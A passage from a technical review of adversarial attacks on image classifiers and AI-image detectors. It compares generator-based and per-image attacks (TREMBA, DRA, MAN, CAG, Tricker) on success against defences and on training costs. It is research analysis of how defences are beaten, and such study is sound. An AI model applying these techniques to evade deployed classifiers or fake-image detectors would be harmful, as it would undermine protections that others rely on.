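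TREMBA needs few queries against undefended ImageNet classifiers. With a generator trained on VGG-16, ResNet-18, SqueezeNet and GoogLeNet together, it fooled four other classifiers on every image at a budget of 8, using an average of 61 to 183 queries.

To attack defended targets, Huang and Zhang trained new generators on defended surrogates. On ImageNet, the surrogate was an adversarially trained ResNet-152 with extra layers that denoise its internal features. The target was a ResNeXt-101, the most robust network the same project had released. On CIFAR-10, the surrogate was the public network from Mądry's group, and the target was a ResNeXt with the same kind of adversarial training. The budget was again 8, with a limit of 50,000 queries per image.

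| Attack | CIFAR-10 success | Queries | ImageNet success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search over pixels | 32.2% | 24,521 | 29.7% | 26,526 |
| AutoZOOM | 33.7% | 14,870 | 38.8% | 14,605 |
| TREMBA | 42.7% | 2,528 | 49.6% | 5,985 |
| TREMBA with improved starting point | 41.6% | 4,994 | 50.4% | 4,771 |

Huang and Zhang adjust every attack's average query count to the highest success rate in the comparison, which leaves out images on which even the best attack fails. For TREMBA on the defended ImageNet network, this leaves out about half of all images. If each failed search ran to the query limit, the average over all images was about 28,000 queries rather than the reported 5,985.

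To improve the starting point, Huang and Zhang adjust z with 100 steps of gradient descent on the surrogate before the first query. They added this step because they expected a generator to be less capable against a defended network, so the encoder's output might be a poor place to start. The step cut queries by a fifth on ImageNet but nearly doubled them on CIFAR-10.

TREMBA's generator can be reused across architectures that share a defence. These experiments don't test whether a generator trained on an undefended surrogate can be reused on a defended target. Djilani and colleagues tested this in *RobustBlack*, where TREMBA succeeded on only 3.6% of images against a robust ResNet-50. They also used half the budget and far fewer queries, so the surrogate isn't the only difference between the two studies. But Huang and Zhang would have had little reason to switch to defended surrogates if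 ordinary ones had been good enough.

The attacker can also change the budget ε after training, because ε only scales the generator's output. A generator trained at a budget of 8 still beat the competing attacks at budgets of about 5 and 10. Changing the target class requires a new TREMBA generator, although some other generators can cover many classes.

### Searching a model of the data

AutoZOOM, the strongest of the competing attacks on defended networks, also searches an embedding, but its autoencoder learns only to reconstruct images. Training involves no classifier, so the autoencoder doesn't need retraining for a new defence.

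The drawback is that AutoZOOM searches more slowly. On the undefended ImageNet classifiers, it needed roughly 20 to 70 times as many queries as TREMBA, counting some failures as 50,000 queries. On the two defended targets, it needed about 2 to 6 times as many. Training on a surrogate seems to help less when the target is robust, even if the surrogate is robust too. Huang and Zhang suspect that AutoZOOM does comparatively well on these targets because its perturbations are smooth, which fits the earlier evidence on smoothing.

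Song, Shu and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, made adversarial examples without starting from an existing image. They trained a generative model on the data alone to produce realistic pictures of a chosen class from a random code. To attack a classifier, they kept the model fixed and searched for a code whose picture still belonged to the chosen class but got a different label from the classifier. They had to repeat this search for each picture and each classifier, but did not have to retrain the model, whereas AT-GAN starts from a similar model and retrains its weights for each target. Song and colleagues reported success above 84% on every dataset they tested and concluded that such examples can get past adversarial training.

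That figure isn't comparable to TREMBA's 49.6% because this attack, like AT-GAN, doesn't start from an original image and so has no perturbation budget. It can produce any picture the model can generate, including unusual ones that the classifier might have mislabelled without an attacker. Adversarial training against small changes doesn't cover such pictures, and neither does a certificate for small changes.

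Mahmood and Rathbun put attacks that abandon the usual limits on perturbation size in a separate category, and argue that success rates are comparable only when the attacks work under the same conditions. The same caution applies to AdvFoolGen, a 2020 attack by Ding, Thakur and Li. It generates images from the same feature space as natural ones, and these are meant to keep fooling a classifier after the defender adds new protection.

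### A ready-made image model

The per-image attack by Shaar and colleagues requires no generator training. It searches the latent code of a publicly available Stable Diffusion component. The search uses only a surrogate's gradients, so the attacker can try the finished image on any number of defences without further work. Each image takes 150 steps, or about 38 seconds on a 2017 data-centre GPU, whereas the fastest attack in the comparison took half a second.

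With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the attack scored 57.6% against an adversarially trained classifier, 64.1% against randomised smoothing, 63.9% against DiffPure, 77.3% against NRP and 91.3% against HGD. With VGG-16 it did better, averaging 87.5% over the five defences. The adversarially trained classifier is probably the one from the 2026 benchmark, because each of the seven attacks tested on it in both papers has nearly the same score in each, within a point. If so, its clean error is about 39%, and the new attack adds about 18 points with ResNet-50 and 35 with VGG-16. The best generator in the benchmark added about 3 points.

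Much of this advantage may come from larger perturbations. The nominal budget is 16 levels, but the attack enforces it only with a penalty. Shaar and colleagues report image quality as a peak signal-to-noise ratio, which falls as the changes grow. An attack that stays within the budget cannot score below 24.05 decibels, the ratio when every pixel value changes by exactly 16 levels. Their attack averages 22.26 decibels with ResNet-50 and 18.75 with VGG-16, which corresponds to typical changes of about 20 and 29 levels. Varying the nominal budget from 4 to 32 moved average success only between 89.5% and 89.9%, which also suggests that the penalty hardly restrains the attack.

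The changes are also visible. In a study, eight participants took 19% of the attacked images for originals, compared with 91.5% of the unaltered ones. One pixel-based attack was about as easy to spot (19.2%) and another was easier (11.5%), so visibility isn't unique to this attack. But the attack's scores aren't results for a budget of 16, and they don't show that a bounded generator could match them.

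### Robust surrogates

An attacker who wants to keep both the budget and the single forward pass can change the surrogate instead. This takes extra work once, but the attack built on the surrogate needs no further work for each new defence.

In *Defense That Attacks*, attacks made with robust surrogates worked much better against robust targets than attacks made with ordinary surrogates, even though the surrogates were small networks, such as DenseNet-121 and ViT-Tiny, and the targets were larger, with many from other families. Robust surrogates also did better when the attack crossed between convolutional networks and transformers, in either direction. Transfer was strongest within each type, leaving robust convolutional targets with 9.0% accuracy and robust transformer targets with 12.0%.

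The study attributes this to the image features each network uses. It scored each pixel's influence on the classification. For a picture of an ostrich, the robust DenseNet-121 relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary version relied more on feather texture and patches of background. Other classifiers are more likely to depend on an ostrich's legs than on the particular texture one network uses. This explanation is plausible, but a handful of pictures can't establish it.

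The targets in this study were only mildly robust, since their adversarial training used a budget of 2 and the attack used 16. With full access, 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 5 reduced all 36 robust networks to below 13% accuracy. At 16, nearly every image must have some perturbation that works, and the only difficulty is finding it without access to the target. The results are therefore good evidence that robust surrogates point an attack in the right direction, but weaker evidence of how often it would succeed against a strongly defended classifier. Against such classifiers, *RobustBlack* found an average gain of only about 6.5 points at a budget of 4.

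### Fine-tuned surrogates

DRA, the strongest attack on the adversarially trained classifier in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, changes the surrogate without adversarial training. It fine-tunes an ordinary ResNet-50 to minimise, in outline,

classification loss + λ · distance( ∇ₓ log p_θ(y|x), ∇ₓ log p(x|y) )

The first gradient is the direction in which the surrogate becomes more confident that x belongs to class y. The second is the direction in which real images of class y become more common. Nobody knows the second exactly, so the attacker has to estimate it from data. If the two agree, an attack that lowers the surrogate's confidence also moves the image away from real pictures of its class, which should affect other classifiers too.

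In the benchmark, attacks that modify the surrogate run on top of MI-FGSM by default. DRA and plain MI-FGSM therefore probably differ only in the surrogate, so comparing their scores should show how much the fine-tuning contributes. The table also includes AWT, which adjusts the surrogate's weights during the attack, and the best score any of the five true generators reached against each defence.

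| Attack | HGD | NRP | DiffPure | Randomised smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM, ordinary ResNet-50 | 17.9% | 58.5% | 13.3% | 27.4% | 40.6% |
| DRA, fine-tuned ResNet-50 | 93.2% | 86.4% | 75.3% | 85.7% | 70.8% |
| AWT, adjusted ResNet-50 | 77.4% | 80.5% | 49.2% | 44.9% | 50.5% |
| Best generator | 97.3% | 70.8% | 46.9% | 36.0% | 42.5% |

Fine-tuning raised success against DiffPure from 13.3% to 75.3%, and raised it substantially against the other defences too. Assuming the estimated clean error of 39.4%, DRA made the adversarially trained classifier mislabel about half of the inputs it had classified correctly, while the best generator did so for about one in twenty.

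DRA also worked on undefended classifiers, with success rates from 75.3% to 97.8%. In *RobustBlack*, switching to robust surrogates lowered the success rate against an ordinary ResNet-50 by 35 points. An attacker who doesn't know whether the target has a defence would therefore do better with DRA's surrogate, at least at a budget of 16.

Retraining the surrogate isn't enough by itself to defeat the adversarially trained classifier. Several other attacks in the benchmark train or fine-tune a surrogate, for example to agree with a second network, copy a teacher network or imitate low-precision arithmetic. All of these except AWT scored between 40.4% and 45.3% against that classifier, barely above its estimated clean error.

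Unlike a one-pass generator, DRA still needs a new gradient search for every image. Huang and Zhang trained TREMBA's generator on robust surrogates for its defended targets, Xiao and colleagues trained AdvGAN on a robust MNIST network, and Bose and colleagues harden the surrogate while the generator trains. But none of these studies tests a plain one-pass generator on modern robust ImageNet classifiers, and the benchmark by Wang and colleagues doesn't pair a generator with DRA's surrogate.

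A ResNet-50 fine-tuned with DRA could replace the ordinary one in generator training without any other change, because it is still a frozen network that supplies gradients. It is uncertain how much of DRA's success would carry over, because a generator has to use one set of weights for all images, and because losses such as LTP's depend on features in the middle of the network, which DRA's fine-tuning doesn't target directly. A simple comparison would be to train the same generator twice, once with the original ResNet-50 and once with the fine-tuned one, and test both against the same adversarially trained classifier at the same perturbation budget.

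## What training and retraining cost

That comparison would take about eight hours on one consumer graphics card, judging by the training times Wu and colleagues report for dSVA. They trained each generator for one epoch on the 1.28 million ImageNet training images, using one RTX 4090. Training with one surrogate took up to four hours, which they describe as comparable to earlier methods.

| Surrogate | Distance between patches | Training time | Time per training image |
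|---|---|---|---|
| DINO or MAE | 16 pixels | about 4 hours | 11 ms |
| Both | 16 pixels | about 7 hours | 20 ms |
| DINO or MAE | 8 pixels | about 13 hours | 37 ms |
| Both | 8 pixels | about 25 hours | 70 ms |

Halving the distance between patches gives the surrogate roughly four times as many patches to process. With both surrogates, this added 18 hours of training. The fooling rate rose in seven of eight tests on datasets of small images, but fell on all nine classifiers of birds, cars and aircraft.

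Generators for narrower tasks can take less training. *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks* trains a generator called Tricker, which alters AI-made pictures so that a detector takes them for real photographs. Each Tricker trained on only 4,000 images for 0.8 to 3.2 hours on one workstation GPU, depending on the detector. The study trained a separate Tricker for each of the 20 combinations of four detectors and five image models, which took about 47 hours in total. In *GENADA*, the generators for time-series data stopped improving after 10 to 100 epochs, so the length of a run can vary tenfold even within one study.

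### The break-even number of images

If training takes T seconds, a per-image attack takes t_A seconds per image and the generator takes t_G, the generator becomes the faster choice after

N = T / (t_A − t_G)

images. Suppose training takes 4 hours, the per-image attack 0.05 seconds and the generator 0.005 seconds. Then N = 14,400 / 0.045 = 320,000 images.

Most studies in this field test on about 1,000 images. At these speeds, the per-image attack would finish such a test in 50 seconds, while the generator would need 4 hours and 5 seconds. Each retraining adds another 320,000 images to the break-even point. An attacker who trains once on the original classifier and again for each of three defended versions would have to attack 1.28 million images, as many as the ImageNet training set contains, before the generators saved any time.

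Retraining may take fewer epochs than the first training if the attacker starts from the old weights. If it took one epoch instead of about 40, as in Hu and Tan's malware experiments, each retraining would add only 8,000 images. But that ratio didn't always hold in the later malware study, and nobody seems to have measured the difference for image classifiers with modern defences.

The speeds in the example are assumptions, and slower per-image attacks change the result a great deal. To recover 4 hours of training within 1,000 images, the generator would have to save 14.4 seconds per image. The latent-code attack by Shaar and colleagues takes about 38 seconds per image, which is slow enough to allow that saving, and they found diffusion-based attacks slower still. The Tricker study measured break-even points directly by comparing Tricker, which takes 13 milliseconds per image, with MIG and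 MuMoDIG, two per-image attacks designed for transfer.

| Detector | Tricker's training | MIG, per image | Break-even with MIG | MuMoDIG, per image | Break-even with MuMoDIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D³ | 2.7 hours | 15.78 s | 608 images | 5.55 s | 1,730 images |
| RINE | 2.8 hours | 7.79 s | 1,296 images | 2.16 s | 4,693 images |
| SPAI | 3.2 hours | 8.85 s | 1,322 images | 2.35 s | 4,998 images |
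| GramNet | 0.8 hours | 0.37 s | 7,956 images | 0.49 s | 5,954 images |

So a test of 1,000 images can repay the training, though it does so in only one of these eight comparisons. GramNet has the shortest training and the highest break-even points, which looks odd until one separates the cost of the generator from that of the classifier. Let M be the number of images processed in training, counting repeats, and K the number of gradients that the per-image attack computes for each image. Let g be the cost of a training pass through the generator and c the cost of a gradient through the classifier. Ignoring the generator's short running time after training,

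N ≈ M · (g + c) / (K · c) = (M / K) · (1 + g / c)

For a small classifier like GramNet, c is small, so per-image attacks take little compute and nearly all of the training time is spent on the generator itself. For a large classifier, g/c approaches zero and N approaches M/K.

In the formula, a slow defence such as a diffusion purifier raises c, so both kinds of attack take more computation, and the break-even point falls no lower than M/K. For one epoch on ImageNet and a 20-step attack, M/K is 64,000 images. A slow defence therefore doesn't make a generator an efficient choice unless the attacker can train it on fewer images.

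An attacker who cares only about success may break even with fewer images. In one Tricker experiment on RINE, with a loss that put little weight on image quality, the success rate reached nearly 99% by the third epoch. The rest of the training mainly made the changes less visible. Three epochs take about 12 minutes, which would lower the break-even point with MIG from 1,296 images to about 90. However, none of the detectors had been adversarially trained, and a harder target might need the full schedule.

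### How the comparison attack changes the answer

Once trained, AdvGAN needs under 0.01 seconds for 1,000 images, but how much time that saves depends on which attack it is compared with. *Towards Efficiently Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in IoT Systems* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2021), a longer version of the AI-GAN paper, adds a figure for PGD. Xiao and colleagues don't say how long AdvGAN took to train, so the last column below assumes one hour.

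| Per-image attack | Time for 1,000 examples | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.06 s | at least 60 million images |
| PGD | 0.7 s | about 5 million images |
| Slow optimisation attack | more than 3 hours | at most 333 images |

Even the speed of a single attack, PGD, differs widely between papers. *CAG* (Phan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) reports that its generator attacked 10,000 CIFAR-10 images in 1.44 seconds, while PGD with up to 50 steps took 12 minutes and 56 seconds, about 540 times as long. That is about 1.6 milliseconds per step and image for PGD, compared with 0.035 milliseconds in the 2021 paper, if that paper's 20-step setting also applies to its timing. At the faster rate, PGD would have taken about 18 seconds, only 12 times as long as the generator. Different networks and hardware may explain part of the gap, but running PGD on small batches would also slow it down.

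The generator's speed advantage over per-image attacks grows with larger classifiers, because its own running time stays the same while each gradient takes longer to compute. *PAR-AdvGAN* (2025) found that its generator was 1.9 times as fast as FGSM, the fastest per-image attack, with Inception-v3 as the source model, 2.5 times as fast with Inception-v4 and 4.4 times as fast with Inception-ResNet-v2. Stronger per-image attacks often use an inner loop to compute several gradients at each step. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) found that these attacks ran more slowly than MI-FGSM and other attacks without an inner loop.

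A break-even point also doesn't measure how well the attacks work. On the detectors they were built for, Tricker, MIG and MuMoDIG all reduced the share of fakes caught to below 2% on average. On other detectors, the share caught was about 68% with Tricker, 51% with MuMoDIG and 46% with MIG. An attacker who needs transfer to other detectors would save time with Tricker but fool those detectors less often.

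### Counting training runs

Because a targeted generator is usually trained for one class and one classifier, the number of training runs is the number of target classes multiplied by the number of defences. At 4 hours per run on one graphics card, ten classes and four defences take 40 runs, or 160 GPU-hours. Covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes against the same four defences would take 16,000 GPU-hours, or nearly two years on a single card.

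Having to train a separate generator for each target class has limited comparisons between attacks. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) compares its per-image attack with TTP and calculates that a full comparison would need 4,000 TTP generators, one for each combination of four surrogates and 1,000 classes. It calls this "computationally prohibitive" and uses ten published generators instead. Phan and colleagues wanted to compare CAG with the 2017 generator of Poursaeed and colleagues on all 1,000 classes, but had the resources to train it for only five. Bai and colleagues name retraining for each new target as one of two main weaknesses of earlier generators, and their longer paper notes that attacking ten target classes requires ten AdvGANs.

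The 4-hour estimate assumes that the defence doesn't slow down each update. A diffusion purifier could make each update take roughly 95 times as long, even with one random draw, so the run would take about 16 days.

### One generator for many classes

*Once a MAN*, by Han, Dong and colleagues, trains one generator for all target classes instead of one for each. The generator, MAN, takes the target label as a second input. During training, each image gets a random target, and the loss is lower when the classifier chooses that target. One version of MAN attaches the label to the image's internal features as extra channels. The other uses the label to strengthen some of the existing feature channels and weaken others.

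| To cover all 1,000 ImageNet classes | One generator per class | MAN |
|---|---|---|
| Generators | 1,000 | 1 |
| Training updates in total | 120 million | 280,000 |
| Weights in total | 7.84 billion | 8.6 or 10.7 million |

Training MAN once takes about 2.3 times as long as training a single-class generator once. If the single-class generator takes 4 GPU-hours, MAN would take about 9.2, and covering four defences would take about 37, whether there are ten target classes or 1,000.

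A generator can learn to target every class with little loss of success on the classifier it trained on. On ImageNet, MAN moved at least 98% of images into the chosen class when attacking that classifier. Han and colleagues made a fair comparison with a single-class version only on CIFAR-10, where both versions had the same number of updates and the same target class. Training on all classes reduced success on the training classifier from 99.7% to 99.2%, but raised it on the three other classifiers, for example from 58.7% to 67.7% on VGG-16. They suspect that competition between targets forces the generator to learn more general patterns. Transfer on ImageNet was much weaker, at about 2% from VGG-16 to ResNet-152, and the single-class version did no better there.

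CAG stores what it learns about each class in a trainable map the same size as the image. The generator receives the maps for the true and target classes, along with a heat map of the regions that most influence the classifier. On ImageNet, the generator's weights take up 30 MB and the class maps 192 MB, compared with about 30 GB for 1,000 separate generators. Storage grows by about 0.2 MB with each added class, rather than 30 MB.

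Phan and colleagues found little loss of success on ImageNet. Against the classifiers used in training, CAG succeeded on 97.7% of images for the same five target classes, while separate generators with the same architecture succeeded on 98.1%. Against unseen classifiers, CAG succeeded more often (94.6% compared with 85.7%). Part of that lead may come from other features of CAG, such as randomly removing parts of the perturbation during training. On CIFAR-10, CAG succeeded slightly less often than PGD (97.3% compared with 99.6%).

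CAG needs the true label of every image it attacks and a separate classifier to produce the heat map. It also trains for many epochs, 500 on CIFAR-10 and 20 on ImageNet, compared with one on ImageNet for dSVA. Phan and colleagues found that CAG converged slowly on ImageNet when trained against one classifier, so they trained it against three at once.

AI-GAN also takes the target class as an input. It trains a discriminator to classify adversarial examples correctly, and generating some of those examples with a seven-step PGD attack adds work to every update. On CIFAR-10, its attacks succeeded on 95.4% of images against ResNet and 95.8% against Wide ResNet. Bai and colleagues list AdvGAN at 99.3% and 94.7% for the same two networks, but they seem to have swapped the figures, because Xiao and colleagues give 99.3% for Wide ResNet. If so, AI-GAN's success rate is about 3.5 points lower than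 AdvGAN's on Wide ResNet and 0.7 points higher on ResNet.

One generator can't always cover every class well. According to *CLIP-Guided Generative Networks for Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2024), five of its generators covering 200 classes each perform about as well as 20 generators covering 50 each from the older C-GSP method. Success fell for both methods as the number of classes per generator grew. The new generators receive a text description of the target class, which seems to help them distinguish many classes.

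These generators handle only the classes they saw in training. *Breaking Dataset Boundaries* (Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi, 2025) replaces the label with an example picture of the target class, so that the generator can aim at classes it has never seen. The generator was trained on 200 ImageNet classes and tested on the other 800. Against the classifier used in training, it succeeded on 53% to 63% of images, while the text-guided generators succeeded on less than 4%. It also trained about three times as fast as earlier multi-class methods. However, its success rate is lower than those of MAN and CAG on their known classes.

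The amount of training an attacker needs still depends on the number of defences. Against a ResNet-50 adversarially trained to resist per-pixel changes, the generators of Gonçalves and colleagues got only 0.2% to 0.6% of images classified as the target class. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would score 0.1%. The attacker can change the target class without retraining, but would still have to retrain for this defence.

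### Costs that GPU-hours leave out

Attackers mostly need to collect training data only once, because they can reuse the same pictures for every retraining. The amount varies from Tricker's 4,000 pictures to the full ImageNet training set. TTP needs 50,000 source pictures and another 1,300 for each target class. Naseer and colleagues took their target pictures from the ImageNet training set, which the target classifiers had also been trained on. Gonçalves and colleagues call this data leakage and argue that it makes tests unrealistic, since the owner of a medical or financial classifier would probably keep its training data private.

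The attacker needs access again for each new defended classifier, and labels obtained by querying the old one may no longer be right. With dynamic distillation, the useful queries depend on what the generator currently produces, so the attacker can't collect them all in advance. At ten queries per second, the 38 million queries of the robustness-stealing attack would take 44 days, and the owner could notice or block them at any point. Searching a fixed generator's input, as TREMBA does, avoids retraining but requires queries for each image instead.

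Tuning multiplies the number of runs. Han and colleagues weighted the term that keeps images close to the originals at 100 on ImageNet and 800 on CIFAR-10. In the Tricker experiments, increasing a similar weight lowered success from nearly 99% to about 82%. Nakka and Salzmann tried about five layers for LTP before choosing one. An attacker who tried five settings for each of the 40 runs above would use 800 GPU-hours instead of 160. Settings that work well against an undefended classifier may work poorly against a defended one. For example, the CDA generators needed earlier stopping for defended targets.

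Some runs also fail or give disappointing results. Bai and colleagues describe ordinary generative adversarial network training as very unstable, and they add a robust discriminator partly to stabilize it. Generators trained without a discriminator avoid this instability. Published training times usually cover only successful runs, so they probably understate the total time required.

### The defender's cost

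Adversarial training also takes a lot of compute for the defender. With K-step PGD, each epoch takes K gradient passes per image for the attack and one more to update the classifier. Seven steps and 90 epochs, for example, require 8 × 90 = 720 passes per image. An attacker who trains a generator of similar size to the classifier for one epoch needs about two passes per image, one through each network, so the defender does about 360 times as much computation. If the attacker's run takes 4 GPU-hours, the defender's would take about 1,440 on the same hardware.

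Those settings are assumptions, but the scale fits what researchers say about ImageNet. Bai and colleagues limited their ImageNet experiment to 50 classes, explaining that adversarial training on the full dataset can require 128 GPUs and was out of their reach. One hour on 128 GPUs uses as much GPU time as training 32 generators for 4 hours each. Faster methods narrow the difference. One-step adversarial training for 15 epochs, for example, would need about 30 passes per image, 15 times the attacker's two.

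An attacker with full access can usually retrain an untargeted generator with much less compute than the defender used to train the classifier. However, a targeted attacker who trains a separate generator for each of 1,000 classes would need 4,000 GPU-hours, more than the defender's 1,440, while a single multi-class generator would need about 9. Retraining also doesn't guarantee a successful attack. Even with full access, AdvGAN made Mądry's MNIST network mislabel only about 11% of digits, so most of the defender's protection would survive any number of new generators.

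A defender can avoid training by downloading a public robust classifier, but an attacker can download the same weights and gain full access to the model. A defender can also add a ready-made diffusion purifier without retraining the classifier, but this adds computation to every prediction, including those for harmless images.

### Robustness tests and large-scale use

For measuring robustness, per-image attacks usually take less compute and are more informative than generative ones. Testing 20 defended classifiers on 1,000 images each would mean training 20 generators, which takes 80 GPU-hours at 4 hours each. A thorough per-image attack that took 2 seconds per image would finish in about 11 hours, and generators would use less compute only above about 7,200 images per classifier. The tester also wants the strongest attack available, because a weak one makes the classifier look safer than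 it is. AutoAttack, the standard choice, searches separately for each image and so avoids the amortisation gap.

Bai and colleagues argue that efficiency matters as much as strength when testing everyday devices, and present AI-GAN as a good tool for such tests. But in their own timings, PGD needed only 0.7 seconds for 1,000 attacks, so a trained generator would save less than a second on a test of that size. A generator can still be a useful extra test because it may expose a failure that PGD misses when its gradient steps are bad.

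Generators are more attractive when someone needs millions of adversarial examples against a classifier that stays the same, or has little time to make each one. Video at 30 frames per second, for example, allows 33 milliseconds per frame. Tricker took 13 milliseconds, while MIG and MuMoDIG took at least 370, which is too slow whatever the break-even point.

Adversarial training needs many adversarial examples. Han and colleagues fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 classifier with 40,000 updates of 64 adversarial images each, or about 2.6 million images. They compared MAN, a single multi-class generator, with sets of single-class generators. Under MI-FGSM, a per-image attack, the fine-tuned classifier was 63.4% accurate after training with one single-class generator, 73.9% with five, 79.1% with ten and 81.1% with one version of MAN. That version did slightly better than the ten single-class generators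 and needed only a fraction of the training they did.

However, Han and colleagues generated all the test examples using the classifier before fine-tuning. The 81.1% accuracy therefore measures resistance to transferred attacks, and would probably be lower under an attack computed on the fine-tuned classifier. They also kept the generators fixed while the classifier changed. Retraining the generators as well would use up some of the time they were supposed to save.
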